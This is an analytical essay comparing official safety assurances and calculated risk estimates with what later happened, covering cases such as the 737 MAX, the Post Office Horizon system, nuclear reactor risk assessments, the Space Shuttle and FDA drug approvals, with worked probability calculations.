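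The decision looks less reckless once one works out what the estimate meant for those months. The 15 crashes were spread over 30 years and a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft. By March 2019 there were only 387, so the expected number of crashes in the seven months before the fix was roughly

387 × (7/12) × 15 / (4,800 × 30) ≈ 0.02

That is about a 1 in 40 chance of a crash, still very high by the standards of modern aviation.

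But the estimate assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly. By then two crews had faced the fault, on consecutive flights of the same Lion Air aircraft. The first crew switched off the automatic trim and landed safely, and the second crashed. If half the crews failed instead of one in 100, the expected number of crashes would be 50 times higher, or about one before July. Two flights are a tiny sample, and pilots who had read the directive should have done better. Still, the FAA's calculation depended almost entirely on the one-in-100 assumption, which the little available evidence contradicted.

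On 14 February 2019 the FAA's head of aviation safety told two congressmen that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off". On 10 March an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157. Its crew had switched off the automatic trim, but the aircraft was already so far out of balance that they struggled to hold the nose up. They apparently switched the trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Boeing's assurance failed. Two fatal crashes in well under two years gave the MAX a far worse record than other modern airliners. Boeing also had reason to know better because, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2022), an internal review had already found that MCAS was an "airplane safety issue", and the company had begun to redesign it before issuing the press release. The SEC charged Boeing with negligently misleading investors, and the company paid $200 million without admitting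 or denying the findings.

After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA reviewed the certification of MCAS, and both concluded that Boeing had complied with the regulations. MCAS had also largely done what its designers intended when it received a false reading. The earlier safety record did not cover this kind of failure, because checking a program against its requirements cannot reveal a false assumption about pilots.

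### Post Office Horizon

The British Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system run by Fujitsu, across its branches in 2000. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, soon found shortfalls they could not explain. The Post Office made them pay and prosecuted hundreds of them for theft or false accounting based on Horizon's figures. English courts generally presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and Fujitsu held the records that might have provided it.

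The Post Office said for years that the system was robust. Its clearest public assurance came on 17 August 2015, in reply to a BBC documentary. It said there was "no evidence that faults with the computer system caused money to go missing" at the branches concerned, but there was evidence of user actions, including dishonesty.

More than 500 sub-postmasters sued, and the court's findings showed that the assurance had failed. In *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*, the judge, Fraser (2019), found that the version of Horizon used until 2010 was "not remotely robust". Its successor was slightly better but had not justified the Post Office's confidence, and the system was fairly robust only from about 2017. Fraser compared the Post Office's position to maintaining that the earth is flat. Even the Post Office's expert accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs that had caused lasting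 errors in branch accounts.

Fujitsu's internal records were the most damaging evidence. In February 2006 one of its specialists wrote that a problem "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". In some cases Fujitsu recorded user error as the cause even though Post Office auditors or visiting engineers had seen the fault and ruled out user error.

The Post Office's defence included a mistake about probability. Its barrister suggested that a sub-postmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to lose money through a Horizon bug. Fraser rejected the comparison because Fujitsu's records showed so many affected accounts. But the argument would have been weak even if bugs had been rare. Suppose that 12,000 branches balance their accounts 12 times a year and that a bug creates a false shortfall in one account in 10,000:

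12,000 × 12 / 10,000 ≈ 14 false shortfalls a year

Honest branches with correct accounts never come under suspicion. If theft is about as rare as the bug, about half of the people facing an unexplained shortfall are victims of the software, even though it gets 99.99 percent of accounts right. Prosecutors needed to know how likely a bug was once a shortfall had appeared, and they could not learn this from the system's overall reliability.

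It is less clear who believed the assurance, and Fraser did not decide who knew what. The Post Office depended on Fujitsu for technical information, which was not always accurate. But in July 2016 the chief executive, Paula Vennells, asked for an urgent investigation of one set of complaints, and later the same day a senior manager told staff to stand down. That month the board heard that the company's IT was "not fit for purpose", while the Post Office's solicitors were writing to the sub-postmasters that human error or dishonesty was the most likely cause of shortfalls.

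The judge was blunter about Fujitsu, saying in the hearing transcribed in the High Court of Justice's *Post Office Group Litigation* (2019) that he had "very grave concerns" about whether its employees had told the truth in earlier trials about known bugs. He referred the matter to the Director of Public Prosecutions. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that overturned hundreds more.

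### Secret flaws in Windows

When the US National Security Agency (NSA) finds a flaw in commercial software, it can tell the maker, who can then repair it, or keep it secret and use it for spying. Keeping it secret leaves other users of the software exposed. Officials defended the practice with the idea of "NOBUS", or "nobody but us". In 2013 Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency, said that some flaws took so much computing power to exploit that only the United States could do it, and that he saw no duty to get those repaired. In April 2014 the White House's cybersecurity coordinator, Michael Daniel, described a rigorous process for deciding which flaws to keep secret. Reviewers asked, among other things, how likely someone else was to discover the flaw.

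The government implied that the flaws it kept secret would stay in its hands. Some evidence suggested that it was fairly uncommon for outsiders to discover the same flaws independently. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied about 200 secret flaws and estimated in 2017 that outsiders find roughly 6 percent of such flaws each year. But Daniel's published list of questions included none about theft, although Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had taken a huge number of the agency's files only a year before the list appeared.

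In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a set of hacking tools widely believed to be the NSA's, including one that exploited a flaw in Windows. On 12 May attackers used that tool to spread WannaCry, which locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. In June other attackers used it in NotPetya, which shut down companies around the world. The White House later put the damage from NotPetya at over $10 billion.

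The assurance failed. Microsoft had issued a patch in March, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, so the agency's late disclosure prevented some of the harm, but many organisations had not installed the patch.

### Blaming the user

In all four failures, safety depended on people doing something that nobody had realistically tested whether they could do. AECL expected operators to notice when something was wrong, but its machine stopped very often. One therapist reported 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and the Tyler operator had learned in training that the many safety mechanisms made an overdose virtually impossible. Boeing expected pilots to diagnose, within seconds, a malfunction in a system they had never heard of. The Post Office expected sub-postmasters to detect and challenge errors without the data they needed. The policy on secret flaws relied on hospitals and companies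 fixing their computers quickly if a flaw got out.

AECL, Boeing and the Post Office also had complaints or accident reports that pointed to the fault, and they looked for the cause elsewhere. They had some reason to, since most people who think a computer has made a mistake have probably made one themselves, and a rare fault that depends on typing speed looks like carelessness to an engineer who cannot reproduce it. But AECL and the Post Office also used their own confidence in the system as evidence against the person complaining. When a sub-postmaster who had been one of the Post Office's own trainers said that £2,000 had vanished when he moved it between terminals, the Post Office told him that this could not happen if he had followed the right steps.

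The Therac-25's manufacturer and the Post Office should have changed their minds when they heard the same story from people who did not know each other. The complainants could rarely point this out because they were isolated. Hospitals using the Therac-25 mostly learned of one another's accidents by word of mouth, and many sub-postmasters recall the Post Office's helpline telling them that nobody else was having problems. It took ten months from the first Therac-25 overdose to find a software fault, and nearly twenty years for a court to establish that Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, was unreliable.

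Aviation did much better at this, because independent investigators examine every crash and publish what they find. The FAA knew within days of the Lion Air crash that MCAS was involved, but it left the aircraft in service, relying on its assumption about pilots.

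## Calculated accident rates compared with operating records

AECL's fault tree for the Therac-25 and the FAA's forecast of 15 crashes were both estimates of how often a machine would fail, made before there were enough failures to measure the rate. Nuclear engineers have developed this kind of estimate furthest. Their method, probabilistic risk assessment, calculates how often accidents will happen from estimated rates of equipment failure and human error. Reactors and spacecraft have now run long enough to compare some of the results with their operating records.

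### Calculating a meltdown that nobody has seen

Imagine a much simplified reactor whose core melts if it loses cooling. Analysts first list the events that could start such an accident, here a failure of the electricity grid and a burst pipe. Then they ask which safety systems would also have to fail, and how often each does. Suppose the grid fails once in 10 years and each of two backup generators fails to start 1 time in 50. Suppose also that a large pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and the emergency pumps fail 1 time in 100. Everything within a branch has to go wrong together, so the analysts multiply:

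grid branch: 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.00004 a year

pipe branch: 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year

Either branch is enough to melt the core, so they add the two and get 0.00005 a year, or one meltdown in 20,000 years.

A real assessment has far more branches. The one for Leibstadt, a Swiss nuclear plant, covers more than 200 starting events and 21,730 basic failures, and its documentation is over 10,000 pages long, according to *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018).

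The method is attractive because it can estimate the risk of a meltdown without data on past meltdowns. It relies on failures of parts such as pumps and generators, which are common enough to provide statistics. Those statistics seem mostly sound. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a report by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), says that the failure rates assumed for individual components have generally agreed with operating records.

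Multiplying 0.02 by 0.02 is more dangerous because it assumes that the two generators fail independently. Suppose that in 1 grid failure out of 100, the storm that cut the power also floods both generators. That adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 expected meltdowns a year and makes a meltdown 21 times as likely, although no component has become less reliable.

In 1966 General Electric calculated a one-in-a-million yearly chance of catastrophe by assuming that each of three major subsystems failed once in a hundred years. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, applies the same logic to Fukushima, where the tsunami of March 2011 disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators at once. If each generator had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, 12 of them would fail in the same year about once in 100 billion years.

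An analysis can also omit a whole branch of possible accidents. Analysts began to model fires in detail only after a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in 1975. They began to examine accidents during shutdown after a French study showed that, in some conditions, these could be about as likely as accidents at full power.

### Eight accidents or three

The first full assessment of this kind was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, known as the Rasmussen report after the MIT professor who directed it. It put the chance of a core melt at an American reactor at 1 in 20,000 a year. After a critical review, and shortly before the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said it did not consider the report's overall numbers reliable. The method spread anyway, and later estimates were much lower. Areva claimed 1 in 1.4 million a year for its EPR reactor, and Westinghouse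 claimed 1 in 2 million for its AP1000. Officials at India's nuclear operator gave 1 in 10 million for two Russian-designed reactors, and a former head of the country's Atomic Energy Commission put the chance of an accident at "1-in-infinity".

Raju compared such figures with the operating record. The world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years by the end of 2012, and he counted eight core-damage accidents in that time, or one every 1,906 reactor-years. Two were at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), three at Fukushima (2011), and one each at Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986) and Greifswald in East Germany (1989).

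If the Rasmussen figure had been true of all these reactors, the expected number of accidents would have been 15,247 / 20,000 ≈ 0.76. The Poisson formula gives the probability of seeing exactly n rare, independent accidents when m are expected:

P(n) = mⁿ × e⁻ᵐ / n!

P(8) = 0.76⁸ × e^(−0.76) / 40,320 ≈ 0.0000013

Adding the small chances of nine or more brings the total to about 1 in 700,000, but this figure depends heavily on what counts as an accident.

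| What counts | Accidents | Reactor-years per accident | Chance of at least that many at the Rasmussen rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raju's list | 8 | 1,906 | 1 in 700,000 |
| Raju's list, Fukushima counted once | 6 | 2,541 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Major core damage only | 5 | 3,049 | 1 in 900 |
| Major core damage, Fukushima counted once | 3 | 5,082 | 1 in 24 |

Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, prefer the count of five, which leaves out accidents that melted less than 1 percent of the core. At Saint-Laurent in 1969, 50 kilograms of the more than 100 tonnes of fuel melted. They say some fuel at Greifswald overheated without melting, while Raju describes that accident as a partial meltdown. Raju has a good reason to count Fukushima three times when calculating a rate, since all three reactors contributed to the years of operation. But the Poisson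 formula requires independent accidents, and one tsunami caused all three, so Fukushima should count once for the probabilities in the last column.

Depending on the count, core damage has been about 4 to 10 times as frequent as the Rasmussen report implied. But the report covered American reactors, which have had one such accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. At the report's rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one accident was 17 percent, so one is not remarkable. The Rasmussen figure partly held as an assurance. It was probably too low for the reactors of its day, but by much less than a raw count of eight accidents suggests.

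The makers' newer figures are harder to judge because no EPR or AP1000 was running when these accidents happened. Raju tried to account for this by letting the accident rate fall exponentially as the industry gained experience, to as little as a fiftieth of its starting value. Even then, and with Fukushima counted as one accident, he put the probability that the EPR figure was right at 1 in 100 billion. But that result depends largely on the fiftyfold limit. Areva's claim requires a 740-fold improvement, from one accident in 1,906 reactor-years to one in 1.4 million, so the limit more or less rules it out before any data are considered. Raju does say that readers can choose another limit.

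His argument about insurance may be the better one. He thinks the industry's concern to limit its liability for accidents shows that it does not trust its own numbers. Wheatley and colleagues put the average cost of a core-damage accident at very roughly $100 billion. At Areva's rate the expected cost would be

$100 billion × 0.0000007 ≈ $70,000 per reactor each year

which any power company could afford. Insurers do charge far more than the expected cost for a loss that could bankrupt them, so the companies might want a limit even if they believed the figure. Still, it is odd to ask for protection from something that supposedly happens once in a million years.

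### The regulator's reply

In a 2016 report, the NRC answered critics who had made comparisons like Raju's after Fukushima. It objected mainly that dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as interchangeable. Estimates for 61 American reactors ranged from 1 in 250,000 a year to 1 in 10,000, because cooling systems, sites and the number of backup generators differ. Owners have also changed their plants, partly in response to Three Mile Island and partly because earlier assessments had exposed weak points.

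This argument is reasonable but somewhat circular, because the evidence that reactors differ by a factor of 25 comes from the kind of calculation the critics distrust. The authors also worked for an agency that relies on the method. However, they concede that the range of uncertainty in a typical assessment spans a factor of ten or more, and that this range usually leaves out sabotage, ageing and errors in the model itself. They tell readers to be wary of results with several significant digits. Raju says the same about Areva's figure, which the company published as 7.08 in 10 million.

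There is a way to get more evidence without waiting for more meltdowns. A precursor is an event that could have led to core damage if something else had also gone wrong. Analysts estimate how close each one came, add up the probabilities, and divide by the years of operation. Suppose 100 reactors have two precursors in a year, one with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in core damage and the other with a 4 in 1,000 chance:

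(0.001 + 0.004) / 100 = 0.00005 per reactor-year

Wheatley and colleagues, one of whom works at the Leibstadt plant, did this for several hundred events. They found that the American rate fell roughly a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, when the NRC ordered extensive changes. Since 1980 it has been around 1 in 17,000, close to the 1 in 20,000 typical of the plants' own assessments. This is the best evidence that the calculations for today's American reactors are roughly right.

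Precursor estimates are not independent evidence, because the probability attached to each precursor comes from a risk model. About 30 percent of the significant American precursors between 2000 and 2010 were events that the NRC's models did not include. The method can also miss a rare disaster that starts outside the plant. For Japan, South Korea and India together, it gives about 1 in 740 with the events of March 2011 and about 1 in 7,000 without them, so an estimate made in 2010 would have been about a tenth of the current one.

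The operating record therefore neither confirms nor refutes the estimates for the new designs. India has had no meltdown, so the record doesn't refute the "1-in-infinity" claim either, but no amount of safe operation could support it.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two Shuttles with everyone aboard, or 1 flight in 68. Before the first loss, NASA's managers thought, and testified, that the chance of an accident was 1 in 100,000, according to *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* (Jones, 2021). The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the investigating commission, found that working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

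Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett list several other people's estimates in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*.

| Estimate | Chance of losing the crew | Compared with 2 losses in 135 |
|---|---|---|
| Wiggins, 1982, from engineering judgment | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 15 to 150 times too low |
| Weatherwax, 1983, with more use of failure data | 1 in 35 | twice too high |
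| NASA managers, before 1986 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,500 times too low |
| Working engineers, 1986 | 1 in 100 | 1.5 times too low |
| NASA, 1995, partial assessment | 1 in 131 | half the actual rate |
| NASA, 1998, partial assessment | 1 in 234 | 3.5 times too low |

The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights was about 1 in a million at the managers' rate and 39 percent at the engineers' rate. The managers' assurance failed, and they do not seem to have based it on any calculation.

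NASA lost two space shuttles to hazards it already knew about. In January 1986 a rubber seal leaked on a cold morning and *Challenger* broke up during launch. In 2003 *Columbia* broke up on re-entry because insulating foam had punctured its wing at lift-off. Engineers had known that the seals could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the craft. Benjamin and colleagues blame inadequate testing and the confidence that comes from earlier successes.

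In 2011 NASA analysts used their latest model to estimate in hindsight the risk at each stage of the shuttle programme. They put the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12. If that is right, the managers' figure was more than 8,000 times too low at the start. Benjamin and colleagues then removed from the model what NASA had learned from the two accidents, to see what a careful assessment could have found at the time. Just before the *Challenger* accident, the real risk was about five times what such an assessment would have shown. An honest calculation in 1985 might therefore have produced a figure of about 1 in 50 or 1 in 60, which is too optimistic, but Congress and the astronauts could still have seen from it that the shuttle was dangerous.

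Hindsight may have pushed the 1 in 12 too high, however. The Shuttle flew 24 times before *Challenger* was lost on the 25th flight, and at a constant 1 in 12 the chance of 24 safe flights was

(11/12)²⁴ ≈ 12%

So NASA was rather lucky, or the true risk was a bit lower.

The same caution applies to the last full assessments. In *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, Hamlin, Canga and colleagues calculated a 1 in 85 chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight, with a range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. As they noted, this agrees well with two losses in the first 129 flights, but NASA's analysts had revised the model after *Columbia*, so agreement with a record that includes that loss is a fairly weak test. The model also left out spacewalks, payloads and most work on the ground.

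### Apollo

NASA had made the opposite mistake, overestimating the risk, a decade before the Shuttle flew. During the Apollo programme, one of its assessments put the chance of success at "less than 5 percent". Jones quotes another estimate, that 30 astronauts would die for every three who came back from the Moon.

Six of the seven missions sent to land on the Moon succeeded, and all eleven Apollo crews that flew came home, although three astronauts had died in a fire during a ground test in 1967. If each landing mission had had a 5 percent chance of success, the probability of six or more successes in seven would have been about 1 in 10 million. The assessment implied a 95 percent failure rate, nearly seven times the actual rate of one in seven. But eleven flights are too few to show that Apollo was safe. If each flight had had a 1 in 10 chance of losing its crew, there would have been about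 a 31 percent chance that all eleven crews returned, and Apollo 13 came close to disaster.

The pessimistic estimates may also have turned out wrong partly because they encouraged people to reduce the risk. Jones describes how the fire led to an intense focus on safety, and credits the outcome to people at every level performing far beyond the norm. An estimate made before that effort could have been reasonable at the time.

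NASA's administrator feared that the figures "could do irreparable harm" and ended numerical risk assessment. Jones thinks this decision ultimately caused the Shuttle accidents, because designers who never had to calculate the risk felt free to leave out a means of escape and to put the crew beside the rockets instead of above them. Jones is surely right that people easily forget a risk they decline to estimate, but this explanation puts too much weight on one decision. Wiggins did produce estimates for the Shuttle, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and a bad calculation could have reassured the managers as effectively as none.

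### Adding a margin for unknown risks

NASA engineers routinely keep a reserve in a project's budget, schedule and weight because they know from experience that all three grow. They did not keep one for accident probabilities. In work funded by NASA, Benjamin and colleagues proposed adding a reserve to the calculated risk, equal to a multiple of that risk, for hazards that nobody had thought of or taken seriously enough. They used the histories of earlier programmes to set the multiple according to how the organisation had built the system.

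| Circumstances | Margin, as a multiple of the calculated risk | Main precedent |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights, and the risk has levelled off | 0 | several mature rockets |
| Familiar technology, little time pressure, safety first | about 1 | Delta |
| Moderate time pressure, or new technology with safety first | about 2 | Atlas |
| New technology, real time pressure, cost or schedule as important as safety | about 4 | Space Shuttle |
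| New technology, extreme time pressure, safety well down the list | up to 9 | early Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets |

Suppose NASA will accept at most a 1 in 100 chance of losing a crew on a new spacecraft built under the fourth set of conditions. The known risks then have to come to no more than 1 in 500, because

1/500 + 4 × 1/500 = 1/100

Benjamin and colleagues consider a ratio of 4 typical for a complex system with little or no operating experience. They find a similar ratio for reactors by comparing three accidents with the Rasmussen estimate. They say the report had left out the causes of two of these accidents, which were poor control-room instruments at Three Mile Island and operators' actions at Chernobyl. Counting only Fukushima, which they class as a known risk, gives a rate of about 1 in 15,000, close to the report's 1 in 20,000. But one accident is very weak evidence that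 the two rates agree, and classing Fukushima as a known risk is generous to the report.

The ratios are based on a handful of programmes, and Benjamin and colleagues chose the categories after seeing how those programmes had turned out. They offer the ratios as guidance only. The margin is also meant for use only after a full and competent assessment. Multiplying the Shuttle managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 by ten would still have left it 150 times too low. Even so, a rough correction seems better than the usual practice, which in effect assumes that the unknown risks are zero.

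### Why the first years are usually the worst

Rockets provide the clearest evidence that systems are most dangerous when they are new. Benjamin and colleagues studied 19 families of launcher that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Among those with at least five launches, 21 of the first 75 attempts failed, or 28 percent. Across all launches of the 19 families, 7 percent failed. In the four programmes they examined most closely, the chance of failure halved after about 40 flights.

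Operation exposes faults the designers missed, and engineers then remove them. The Delta rocket started out much safer than Atlas because its builders had adapted an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Reactors show a similar pattern. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened within roughly the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of about one accident per 2,000 reactor-years, or ten times the Rasmussen figure.

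But a system does not become safer just by flying. The Shuttle's risk hardly improved over its first 25 flights, according to *Shuttle Risk Progression*, the study behind NASA's hindsight figures, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. The risk fell by about 40 percent after *Challenger*, when NASA redesigned the boosters. It later rose by about 80 percent when NASA stopped using Freon, a CFC, to apply the foam on the fuel tank and more debris began to hit the craft. NASA recognised how serious this was only after *Columbia*.

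### The Exxon Valdez

In Alaskan oil shipping, the danger probably grew with experience. Tankers had sailed safely through Prince William Sound more than 8,700 times when the *Exxon Valdez* struck Bligh Reef on 24 March 1989. It spilled 10.1 million gallons of oil, or about 240,000 barrels, in under five hours.

Writers on the accident often repeat that Alyeska, the company that ran the terminal, had predicted a spill of this size only once in 241 years. That figure should not be scored without the dated plan itself. Even with the plan, one spill would be weak evidence that the predicted rate was wrong. The tankers had been sailing since 1977, and one spill in twelve years is 20 times the predicted rate, but a spill that comes once in 241 years on average still has about a 5 percent chance of coming in the first twelve.

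The evidence about the preparations for a spill is much stronger. *The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (Skinner and Reilly, 1989), a report to the President by the transport secretary and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, found that the spill was larger than the contingency plans had anticipated. The first equipment to control it took more than ten hours to arrive, and by then nearly all the oil the ship lost was in the water. The plans contained no realistic worst case, and the report concludes that they arguably reinforced "a dangerous complacency". One scenario that Alyeska had worked through involved 4,000 barrels, a sixtieth of what the ship lost.

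Twelve years without a disaster had made the route look safer, which made people less careful. The Alaska Oil Spill Commission, which the state set up to investigate, found that both government and industry had relaxed enforcement and become less alert. The original rules required tankers to slow down for ice or wait for high winds to drop. These precautions had made the route safe, but by the 1980s many crews no longer took them because they caused delays.

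## Surveys of many warnings, approvals and official predictions

Counting every case in a set, whatever its outcome, reduces the selection bias towards disasters like the *Exxon Valdez*. Researchers have done roughly this for health warnings, new drugs, environmental impact statements and insects released to eat weeds. Their headline figures range from under 1 percent to nearly 60 percent, largely because the researchers counted different things.

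### Thirty-one health warnings

Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, wanted to know whether people could have told true warnings from false ones at the time. He used decades of hindsight to judge 31 public alarms about health from 1948 to 1971. The bookseller NHBS lists DDT, fluoridated water, nuclear testing and the contraceptive pill among the subjects. According to a review in *Resources* of Mazur's book, *True Warnings and False Alarms*, 18 of the 31 warnings (about 58 percent) proved valid.

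The true warnings usually looked different from the false ones from the start. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were right more often than those from a government agent or a campaign group. Warnings that appeared on their own were also right more often than those that appeared in the middle of other health scares. Alarms that journalists or campaigners had pushed hard were as likely to be valid as the rest.

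Mazur found these clues in the same 31 cases, so they need testing on others. They also failed in the most famous case, Rachel Carson's 1962 warning about DDT in *Silent Spring*. Carson was writing as a journalist, not a research scientist, and her readers had just lived through a false alarm about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects. Both clues counted against her, yet she was right that DDT was harming wildlife.

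A bigger weakness of the 58 percent figure is that Mazur took the cases from a collection of public controversies that Edward Lawless had published in 1977. The collection contains over 40 case studies, according to the summary of Mazur's research grant on Grantome, a grants database. A warning that everyone accepted at once, or that nobody noticed, would probably not have become a controversy. Even if the 31 cases had been a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 41 to 74 percent.

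### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precautionary regulation often say it leads governments to act on hazards that don't exist. While preparing its 2001 volume on early warnings, the European Environment Agency invited industry to send examples but received none that were suitable. For the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and collected 88 alleged cases. Most came from a few books, including Mazur's, so their survey overlaps with his.

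Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if a government had acted against the suspected risk, for instance with a ban, restriction or label, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the risk did not exist. Only four cases qualified, the same four that Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) had identified in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They were saccharin, the 1976 US swine flu vaccinations, US regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a blight returned.

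They sorted the other 84 into five groups.

| Group | Example | Why it did not count |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk (about a third of the 88) | acid rain | it had damaged some mountain forests |
| Undecided (about a third) | mobile phones and brain tumours | too little evidence on more than ten years' use |
| No government action | MMR vaccine and autism | health agencies kept recommending the vaccine |
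| Risk defined too narrowly | nuclear power | cost and radioactive waste also mattered |
| One risk traded for another | nitrites in cured meat | they prevent botulism but can form carcinogens |

A reasonable objection is that almost nothing could pass this test, because it is hard to show that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner mention that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. Without the undecided cases, the comparison is between four false alarms and about 29 real risks. False alarms are then about 12 percent of those two groups, instead of under 5 percent of all 88 cases.

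A more important omission is alarms that no government acted on. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. Vaccination rates in Britain fell, but large studies found no link, and ten of the original authors withdrew their support in 2004. Excluding this case makes sense when asking whether governments over-regulate, but it is plainly wrong when asking whether warnings tend to be true, because MMR is one of the clearest false alarms on record.

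Hansen and Tickner also seem too generous to those who warned about nuclear power. They defend the halt in American reactor building partly by citing cost and waste. But a warning about accidents should be judged only on accidents, just as an assurance is judged on the hazard it was about.

Despite these problems, one of Hansen and Tickner's findings holds. About a third of the cases turned out to be real risks, which is a poor record for the people who proposed them, since they chose their own evidence and were mostly trying to show that society overreacts. But this doesn't establish Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed hazards. For that, they would need to know how many precautionary measures governments had taken in total and how many proved unnecessary. Their chapter also appeared in a European Environment Agency volume that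 advocates precaution. In another chapter, *More or less precaution?*, David Gee argues for wider use of the precautionary principle.

False alarms can be both reasonable and expensive. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a flu strain resembling the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918–19, and one of them died. As far as scientists knew, a major epidemic had followed every new strain. The government set aside $135 million for vaccine and inoculated 40 million people, some of whom died as a result, and the epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger, but the committee never really discussed the idea, which would have kept most of the protection at much less risk.

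### Why the two rates differ

Mazur's 58 percent is not the chance that a new technology is dangerous, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 1,000 new products go on sale, each with an assurance that it is safe, and 50 of them are harmful. Someone raises a public alarm about 30 of the harmful products and 20 of the harmless ones. Then 60 percent of the alarms are correct, even though only 5 percent of the products are harmful.

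| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public alarm | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| No alarm | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| All products | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The share of warnings that prove true comes from the top row, and the share of assurances that fail comes from the bottom row:

30 / 50 = 60%

50 / 1,000 = 5%

Mazur's survey roughly measures the first rate. Hansen and Tickner studied an even narrower group, warnings that somebody had already called false, so their result measures neither rate. A study of how often assurances fail has to start from a list of things that experts approved or made predictions about, whether or not anyone objected. The surveys of drugs, impact statements and weed-eating insects do this, with varying success.

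Confusing the two rates can mislead in either direction. A person who knows only that 60 percent of warnings come true may distrust every new product, when 95 percent of them are fine. A company can also cite that 95 percent to dismiss a particular warning, although in the example 60 percent of products with a warning turn out to be harmful, compared with about 2 percent of those without one (20 out of 950). Real warnings may be much less informative than these invented ones, but the overall success rate is still the wrong figure to quote once somebody has raised a specific concern.

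### New drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug when it judges that the benefits outweigh the known risks for a stated use. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) tracked all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They followed the drugs until February 2017, for a median of 11.7 years. Because they started with every approval, they could calculate what share of approved drugs later had safety problems.

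They found that 71 of the drugs, or 32 percent, had at least one "safety event", meaning a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (the most serious kind on an American drug label) or an official safety communication. Only three drugs were withdrawn. A BMJ blog post names them as valdecoxib (a painkiller), tegaserod (for irritable bowel syndrome) and efalizumab (for psoriasis). Tegaserod returned to the market in 2019 for a narrower group of patients.

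Approval doesn't guarantee that a drug has no side effects, so these safety actions don't mean that a third of the approvals failed. A withdrawal means that the original judgment no longer stands, so the assurance failed. A new boxed warning means that doctors had been prescribing the drug without adequate notice of a serious risk, but that it is still worth having for some patients, so the assurance partly held. Some of the safety communications were presumably about less serious risks. On this scoring, 1.4 percent of the approvals failed, up to 31 percent partly held, and the rest have held so far.

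Most of the main trials behind a drug's approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist, so rare or slow harms often appear only once the drug is on sale. The median time from approval to the first safety event was 4.2 years, so a survey that stopped after two years would have missed most of these first events.

Drugs that the FDA approved through its accelerated route, on early evidence of benefit, had safety events at about twice the rate of other drugs. So did drugs it approved just before a regulatory deadline. But drugs with the shortest reviews, under 200 days, had less than half the rate of the others, so these results don't clearly show that haste is dangerous. Perhaps reviewers finish quickly when the data are clean and take until the deadline when they have doubts.

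Other surveys of approvals give similar figures for withdrawals, but not for lesser events.

| New drugs | Withdrawn for safety | Any later safety action |
|---|---|---|
| United States, approved 2001–2010 | 3 of 222 (1.4%) | 71 (32%) |
| Canada, approved 1990–2009 | 19 of 528 (3.6%) | no comparable count |
| US cancer drugs, accelerated approval, 2011–2020 | 2 of 52 (3.8%) | 36 (69%) |

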